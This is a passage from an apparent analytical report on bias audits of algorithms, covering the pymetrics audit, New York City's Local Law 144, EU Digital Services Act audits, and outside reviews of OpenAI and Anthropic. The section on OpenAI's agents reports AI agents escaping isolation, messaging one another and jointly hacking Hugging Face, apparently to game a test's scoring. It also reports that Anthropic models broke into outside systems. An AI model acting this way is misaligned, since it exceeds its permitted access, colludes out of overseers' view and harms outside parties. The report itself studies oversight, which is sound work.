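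The interfaces also omit much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends 186 items of data to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers. For an Instagram post, the figures are 236 and 100. Many of the missing items record the platform's actions, such as whether it reduced a post's visibility. A researcher would need this information to find out whether a platform hides one ethnic group's posts more than another's.

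The team could measure these gaps only because it had collected its own copy of what users see. An auditor who relies only on the official interface cannot tell what is missing.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies usually defend restrictions on privacy grounds. Facebook said it had banned the New York University researchers to protect users' privacy, and cited its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission publicly replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

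Bekavac and Palmieri reject X's claim that its data are too confidential to share, because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, argues that "publicly accessible" data should mean whatever platforms display to the public, and that other parts of the Act can protect privacy. These arguments are strong for posts that a platform already shows to millions of people, but weaker for internal records, which outsiders can't see and which may contain private behaviour.

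Trade secrets are also a concern mainly when auditors request internal data, because a test advertisement or a paired query reveals no code or model weights. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to change a data request if sharing the data would reveal confidential information or seriously weaken security, but it has to propose another way of meeting the researcher's needs.

Bekavac and Palmieri accept that some privacy questions remain, such as which safeguards should apply when the research can't be done with anonymised data. Bias audits often raise this problem, because the auditor needs to know or infer each person's group.

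## Audits done with the company's permission

A company that agrees to an audit can give the auditor its source code, its training data and the recorded sex and race of the people it assessed, all of which outsiders have to guess at. In return, the company usually gets a say in what the auditor examines and publishes. Among bias audits, the fullest public record of such an agreement comes from the audit of pymetrics, a start-up whose software screened job applicants. The auditors published their contract, work plan and budget as well as their results.

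### The terms of the pymetrics audit

pymetrics had applicants play twelve short games based on psychological studies. The employer's best performers in the same job had already played them, and a model scored each applicant by how closely their play matched that of those employees. The model typically recommended the top half of applicants and "highly" recommended the top 30%. pymetrics promised that no model would be deployed unless it met the four-fifths rule for sex and for race at both cut-offs.

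The company pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 under a *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* for a project that ran from 26 March to 31 July 2020, or about $25,000 a month. It also covered the computing. The payment was about twelve times what Ali and colleagues spent on Facebook ads, but the ad figure leaves out the researchers' time.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* why they charged pymetrics for their audit. They acknowledge that taking the company's money would raise doubts about their objectivity, but argue that if people came to trust only unpaid audits, many academics and journalists couldn't afford to do them, and graduate students would be working for nothing. They therefore took the money as a grant to the university, and they say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics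 couldn't withhold payment over a bad result.

The contract gave the auditors less protection than that. After the project ended, pymetrics had up to 30 days to pay the last third of the money. The final report was due within 60 days, so the auditors could wait for payment before delivering it. But the work plan had the two sides discuss the main conclusions once the research was over, and nothing required pymetrics to pay before that discussion.

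pymetrics also wanted protection. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, had to promise not to take a job with any of its competitors before he could see the code, as Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, explains. If such promises also covered paid audits, one audit could disqualify an expert from examining rival products.

The university had to send pymetrics any paper 30 days before submitting it. The company couldn't edit or block the paper, but it could have trade secrets removed. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the auditors describe the fixes in the same paper. Wilson and colleagues borrowed this rule from computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn about it. That reason applies less to a biased hiring model, which rejects people during the 30 days whether or not anyone knows about the bias. Still, a month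 is short compared with the months researchers have waited for platform data under EU law.

### What the two sides agreed to leave out

The auditors agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio or the groups it compared, or its practice of testing for bias only after training a model. They also agreed not to test combined groups, such as Black women. Their audit didn't cover pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use, although the work plan included a walk-through of them. It also didn't cover whether the games measure anything that matters for the job, which the auditors, as computer scientists, didn't feel able to judge.

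An audit that leaves out combined groups can miss a large gap, as in the earlier example of 400 applicants. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in combined groups but worried about the law. Regulators didn't require tests of combined groups, and a company that chose a less accurate model to pass one might face a lawsuit.

Sample size was probably not the obstacle. The contract called for a test set of about 8,000 people, split evenly between two sexes and among five ethnic groups. If each ethnic group was also half men and half women, there were about 800 people in each of the ten combined groups. At that size, a single comparison has about a 77% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%, where the ratio falls to 0.8.

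Leaving out the yearly checks matters even more for an audit of a deployed system. The test set consisted of people who had already played the games for any of pymetrics' clients. The auditors could confirm that a model passed when tested on those people, but they didn't measure the impact ratio among the people who later applied for the job. That ratio may be somewhat lower, because pymetrics appears to have used the same test set to choose which game measurements went into the model.

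### What the auditors saw and found

pymetrics gave the auditors source code and eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that its data scientists start from. Six came from recent work for clients. pymetrics picked five of these at random from the previous six months and added a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last notebook came with the complete data behind one client's model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They did all their work on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, so that no code or data would leak. Afterwards they watched one of the company's data scientists build and deploy a model.

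Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics had passed the audit. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for all seven groups (two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups). The models didn't use sex, race or obvious substitutes for them, such as postcodes, as inputs.

The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data, as a dishonest employer might, for example by supplying data only from white men. Every attempt failed. Either the software found a model that passed despite the bad data, or it found none and the process couldn't continue.

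The software still did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these safeguards reasonable.

The auditors' most detailed analysis concerned missing data. When a player skipped a game, the software filled the gap with the median result of all players. This could distort the scores of some groups more than others, because groups differed in how much data they were missing and in how they played. Men's and women's results differed significantly on 19 of 64 measurements by one statistical test and on 30 by another. When the auditors filled the gaps in the test data in several other ways and retested the company's model, it still met the four-fifths rule, even with a cut-off that only the top 20% of players passed.

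A researcher who played the games under invented identities might have estimated a gap in scores, but couldn't have uncovered most of these findings, including how the software handled missing data and that an employee could skip the bias test.

### How much depended on good faith

Wilson and colleagues say they assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith and that the code, documents and data were the same as those in actual use. The live demonstration supported this, but pymetrics ran the demonstration and had also selected the notebooks. When the auditors tried to cheat the test, they acted as a dishonest client would, not a dishonest vendor. A cryptographic commitment could have tied the audited code to the models used on real applicants, although in 2020 this would have been an unusual thing to ask of a start-up.

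The sample was also small. The seven completed notebooks were about 1% of the more than 600 client projects pymetrics had active between January and October 2020. If 45% of projects had departed from the standard method, five randomly chosen notebooks would all have looked normal about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The shared template makes this less worrying than it would be for unrelated systems. But at least one client had a heavily modified version, and the auditors' conclusions don't extend to customised models or to anything pymetrics released after that summer.

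Other researchers can't repeat the analysis, because the contract required the university to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end. At the company's request, the auditors also removed a section of their report on how pymetrics trains its models. The auditors wrote that report alone, but four of the later academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a note in the paper, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't materially write or alter the methods or results.

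### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The best-known outside investigations of 2026 examined general-purpose models and did not cover bias, but they show what terms the largest AI developers accept.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to look for clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

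*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions and set the dates they could examine. The first six questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the models' behavior. OpenAI said it had blocked both the investigators and its own researchers from accessing the main model.

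The two sides excluded from the review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The public learned some of the most embarrassing facts in these areas from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen its report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI says its outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

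The investigators' access improved as they pointed out gaps. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After two more visits, the investigators had about 1,300. To check how complete these were, they took 100 random messages from their copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of hiring software could similarly compare an employer's records with rejection letters that applicants had kept.

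Time limited the investigators more than access did. Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day to get through them all, and many transcripts were millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, nearly four times the price of the whole pymetrics audit.

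OpenAI used its right to redact to allow only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. Auditors rarely describe this pressure so openly, and it arose even though the investigators received no fee.

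On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that legislators require this if companies don't offer it.

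### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose and asks METR to review them. In October 2026, METR reviewed a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge the report's arguments but could not check its evidence against the underlying records. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

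Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before it announced wider access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

METR received more material for other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February 2026 report, on the risks of AI automating research, it received additional non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. When access varies this much between reviews, it is hard to tell whether a milder verdict means that the company is safer or that the reviewer saw less.

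In November 2026, METR published two assessments based on much wider access. Anthropic provided a private version of its August report and extensive other data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

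In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

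METR also had a harder question to answer than the pymetrics auditors, who could compare a ratio with a threshold of 0.8. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US digital rights group CDT, notes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Without an agreed threshold, readers rely more on the reviewer's judgement, so hidden evidence does more damage.

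### Working inside the company or at a distance

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun working with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with this access are often called "embedded". The six people involved have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic can't veto their reports, although EconoTimes notes that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

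Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has other sources of money, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still needs companies to give it access, and Wijk and colleagues wrote in the Hugging Face report that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. A team that uses a company's computers and offices depends on the company's goodwill even if it never receives a fee.

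Preparing to share records with outsiders can also make a company search them more carefully. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if it hadn't planned to share its records.

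How much a bias auditor gains from working inside a company depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's internal values does little to improve estimates of the gap between groups. An embedded auditor measuring a gap would benefit mainly from the records of real decisions, which also show which software version made each one and whether a recruiter overruled it. That auditor could also find out why a gap exists. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the audience Meta was aiming for with its housing ads, a figure someone inside the company could have looked up.

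Auditors who work at a distance choose their own questions and can publish all their evidence, so others can repeat the test. Repeating an embedded auditor's work is much harder. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Distant auditors also test the product customers use. If paired applications to a live hiring system showed an 8-point gap and an embedded auditor's records showed none, the two might have tested different versions, or the company might have supplied misleading records. An embedded auditor working alone could easily miss either problem.

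For a simple question, such as whether software selects fewer women, a test run from outside the company with enough queries is probably more trustworthy than an inside audit whose evidence nobody else can see. Questions about causes and safeguards, like those in the pymetrics audit, require an auditor with inside access.

### Illinois and the White House Accord

Access so far has depended on what each company was willing to offer. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), Illinois now requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to have an independent audit every year. The law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. California and Virginia have passed measures on who may work as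 an AI auditor.

The Illinois audits seem to be about catastrophic risk, not bias. The Transparency Coalition describes them as the foundation of an act that requires developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, with provisions on cybersecurity and internal governance. Its description lists no duty to compare how a model treats different groups. The act applies to developers of frontier models, so a company that sells hiring software wouldn't need an audit merely because it built its product on someone else's model.

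In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, large AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the pymetrics and OpenAI audits show how much an agreed scope can exclude.

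Desai and Anthropic both describe the Accord in terms of safety, and neither mentions discrimination. A company could presumably include discrimination among the risks it monitors and ask its evaluators to test for it. But nothing in either account suggests that the company must do so, or that an auditor could demand the applicant records needed for a bias test.

### Which companies let auditors in

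pymetrics had good reasons to expect that it would pass. It advertised its software as free of bias, had already published the code for its bias test, and planned to give the auditors' report to clients. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of the audit's success to the fact that the company already had documented practices that they could check. OpenAI's situation was different, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack when the investigators arrived.

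A vendor that suspects its software is biased has less reason to agree to an audit, especially if rejected applicants might later use the findings in court. Suppose that 50 of 100 vendors sell biased software, and that only one of them agrees to an audit, while ten of the other 50 do. Even auditors who make no mistakes will find bias in one of the 11 systems they examine, or 9%, when the true share is 50%. Auditing more volunteers won't correct the error if vendors of biased software remain just as reluctant.

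Published cases also leave out companies that refused and any audits the two sides abandoned. Either party to the pymetrics contract could end it with 90 days' notice, and the company would then have owed only the university's costs up to that point. Wilson and colleagues believed in 2021 that theirs might be the first publicly documented fairness audit of a willing company by outside investigators, so there is no large body of similar cases to compare it with.

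A lawsuit can lead to an audit of a company that would never volunteer for one, as in the settlement over Meta's housing ads, but someone has to sue first. To find out how common bias is, auditors would have to choose the companies themselves, or a law would have to require every company to take part.

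## Bias audits required by law in New York City and the European Union

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited every year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and these cover far more than bias. The platforms hold the data their auditors need, while New York employers often have to get it from the software vendor.

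### Which hiring tools count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. A tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

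The council didn't define "substantially assist". The department did so later, and under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* a tool now counts only if the employer

- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer combines a software score with a recruiter's rating and a written test. New York City's law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each. If all three count equally, the law applies only if the score can overrule the others. The software and applicants may be the same in both cases, and an outsider can't see the weights.

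The computer must also choose at least some of the inputs and their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says that software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply is also exempt, because the people it finds or invites haven't yet applied for a specific job. Software that screens applicants is covered at any stage of hiring, if the job is at least partly based in a New York office or is a remote job attached to one.

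Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. The department said its December 2022 change gave the definition "greater focus".

Employers don't have to tell New York City that they use such a tool or explain why they think a tool is exempt, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

### What the auditor calculates

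For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate results for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but not for age or disability. The employer in the hiring example would have to publish its ratio of 0.73. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, there are 14 combined groups, so the employer's 350 applicants would average 25 per group.

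For tools that only give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, then divides it by the same share for the group where it is highest. This ratio can miss a gap among the applicants who have a real chance of getting the job. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and four women, and the employer interviews only those 20, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

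An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception after public comments, and Wright and colleagues, who counted the published audits, say it was meant to address distorted results from small samples. A percentage threshold does this poorly because it ignores how many people are in the group. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, nearly nine times the 216 people needed to detect an 8-point gap against a large majority. In one of the department's own worked examples, the auditor must include a group of four men because they make up more than 2% of the 168-person sample. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

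The department's other worked example has 2,571 applicants and only one ratio below 0.80, the one for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79; selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Because the group is 0.7% of the sample, the auditor could have left the ratio out. The summary would still have to explain the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio.

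The rules don't ask for confidence intervals or any other measure of uncertainty.

### Which data the auditor may use

The audit must normally use historical data, which are records of real people the tool has assessed. Employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups to compare, but it can hide a disparity at one company. If the employer in the hiring example adds its 350 applicants to 10,000 from other firms, where half the applicants were men, half were women, and the tool selected 30% of each, the pooled impact ratio is 0.99. The employer may publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.73.

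If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The department lets the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant, and requires only an explanation of where the test data came from.

Auditors may not infer applicants' sex or race, whether by software or by hand. The ban prevents errors of inference, but it leaves auditors free to use a method that may be worse. If a client never asked applicants about their race, the auditor can't estimate it from names and addresses, even with a known error rate, but can run the tool on invented applicants who may differ greatly from the real ones.

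The calculations exclude applicants who didn't state their sex or race. The summary includes the number excluded, but there is no limit on it. These missing answers can hide or exaggerate a gap between groups.

### Publication and penalties

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one.

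Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

An employer that skips the audit or the summary faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost about $547,000. A missing notice is also a separate violation, and the law may mean one for each candidate, which would make the penalties far higher. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed noted that the wording is ambiguous. If the 350 applicants in the hiring example all lived in the city and the violations all fell on the first day, the maximum would be $175,000.

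### Counting the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying about four months after enforcement began. In autumn 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

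Some of those employers had no jobs open in the city at the time. Of the 267 that had openings, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

Some of the 95% may have been complying with the law. An employer with no audit report on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done but not published the results. It may also have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, and e-mailed its notices to job applicants, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply. Some of these situations are violations and others are legal, but an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

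They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the search had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool, and a compliance rate can't be calculated without that number. Requiring every large employer to file a short form, even if only to state that it uses no such tool, would provide most of that count.

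### Why the published ratios look so good

The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Taken at face value, that is good news for applicants.

That number is surprisingly low. With samples the size of the one in the hiring example, software with no bias would produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five. There could be an innocent explanation, because pooled audits can include many thousands of people and ratios based on median scores vary less. But Wright and colleagues have reasons to suspect that employers are withholding bad results. Several auditors told Groves's team about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups, took it down before the count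 began, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

This evidence means the published ratios can't be used to estimate how biased New York's hiring software is, though it doesn't show how many audits are hidden.

Under the 2% exception, the reports also left out a fifth of the impact ratios, most of them for indigenous groups. One audit, of the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios by race. Only 13 of the 18 reports were different, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor.

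An employer with a low ratio has a motive not to publish it, because publication gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's penalties. Their example is weak, since the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled with the EEOC for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum city penalty for a year without an audit. But an employer will compare likely costs rather than maximum ones, and the chance of a fine in New York has been very small. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact may since have lowered the federal part of the lawsuit risk.

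### Getting data from vendors

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under the law. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined to take part, so the interviews don't represent every auditor. The interviews also cover only the first six months of enforcement.

Auditors described enormous practical and cultural difficulties in getting data from employers and vendors. Such difficulties are likely because New York City's law puts the whole duty on the employer. The city can regulate an employer with an office in Manhattan, but probably not a software company in another state. Most employers lease their hiring software and may know little about how it works, and the vendor has no duty to help.

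Local Law 144 requires only the impact ratio, and an employer with good records may already have everything the auditor needs to calculate it. Finding out why the ratio is low requires the model or its training data, which normally stay with the vendor.

An employer can try to fix the problem by contract. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advise clients to make vendors promise to support audits and give notice of software changes. A large employer can probably get such terms, but a firm with 50 employees will have to take the vendor's standard contract.

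The department also allows the vendor to commission the audit and collect the data from its customers. This is the easiest way to get a large sample, but it makes the vendor the client of the auditor testing its product. The rules bar an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the vendor or the employer, or who has a financial interest in either. The vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. Groves and colleagues found that their interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

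They conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. Wright and colleagues are a little more hopeful, and think the law's main benefit may come from making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. That seems plausible, but the evidence is self-reports from a few employers.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.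 They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has tested the potential violations in a hearing, and one company may account for several.

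All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only companies that had made some effort to comply. It left out employers that had published nothing, whose violations were presumably the worst.

Few people complained during those two years. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. The department asks for the tool's name and type in each complaint, and an employer that ignores the law won't have given applicants that information. The number of complaints is therefore almost worthless as a measure of compliance.

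The department may not have had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it can but rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems more convincing, because WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. So the improvements mostly affect cases that someone has already reported.

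### What changed in 2026

Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026, WilmerHale reports. The mayor has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and data division. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The administration, which Levine represented at a city council hearing on AI in October, has a strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

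The rules will probably stay as they are for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) covers July 2026 to June 2027, and its planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring-tool rules concern hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral costs. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of hiring tools, but only of their effects on the city's own employees. More staff can catch employers that skip the audit, but can do little about an employer that gives its software slightly less weight in hiring decisions and declares itself exempt.

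Other states haven't copied New York's audit requirement. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires disclosure instead of an audit, Cunningham and Witt explain. When someone sues, Connecticut courts may consider the company's own testing for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, but unlike New York, it doesn't require testing for bias.

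### The yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, from handling complaints to keeping a public archive of advertisements. These services must also give researchers data under Article 40.

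One of those duties requires each company to assess the systemic risks its service creates, including discrimination by its algorithmic systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have the audit | Employers that use a covered hiring tool | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
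| What the auditor can see | Whatever the employer and vendor provide | All relevant data and premises, with answers to questions |
| What the auditor reports | Impact ratios by sex and race | An opinion on compliance: positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| What must follow a bad result | Nothing under this law | The company adopts the recommended measures or explains why not |

The EU's rules on independence are stricter. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still picks the auditor, which gives a firm that hopes to be rehired an incentive to report favourably.

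The market for audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act differs from New York City's. Groves and colleagues note that the management consultancies offering these audits were not doing any under Local Law 144 in 2023. An audit under Article 37 of the Act resembles a financial audit, in which a large team works through a company's procedures and records.

EU law gives auditors a far stronger right to data than the pymetrics auditors could negotiate or a New York auditor can demand from a vendor. An auditor of Facebook could ask how many men and women in the EU saw each job advertisement and what audience the company's software targeted, which Imana and colleagues could only estimate.

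But the Act doesn't require the auditor to calculate that gap. A positive opinion on the risk duties means the platform assessed its risks and responded to them as the Act requires. A platform could receive one by carefully assessing discrimination in job advertising, and the public might still not learn whether women see fewer of the ads. A negative opinion may result from a failure unrelated to bias. Platforms may also remove confidential information from the published report, so readers can face the same difficulty as with METR's redacted assessments.

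Under New York's law, by contrast, anyone can understand what a ratio of 0.73 means and compare it with another employer's, but the auditor has no right to the records used to calculate it. Neither law combines the two approaches now, but a law could require vendors to give auditors the decisions and group data for every customer, and require the auditors to publish the same ratios for each one.

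Violations are also easier to see when the law binds the company that holds the data. The European Commission decides which services are large enough to require an audit and publishes their names, so anyone can check whether a listed service is missing its audit report. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A platform can't avoid the audit by saying that its algorithm is only one factor among several. However, the list is short and leaves out employers' hiring software.

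## What it costs to correct bias in a system already in use

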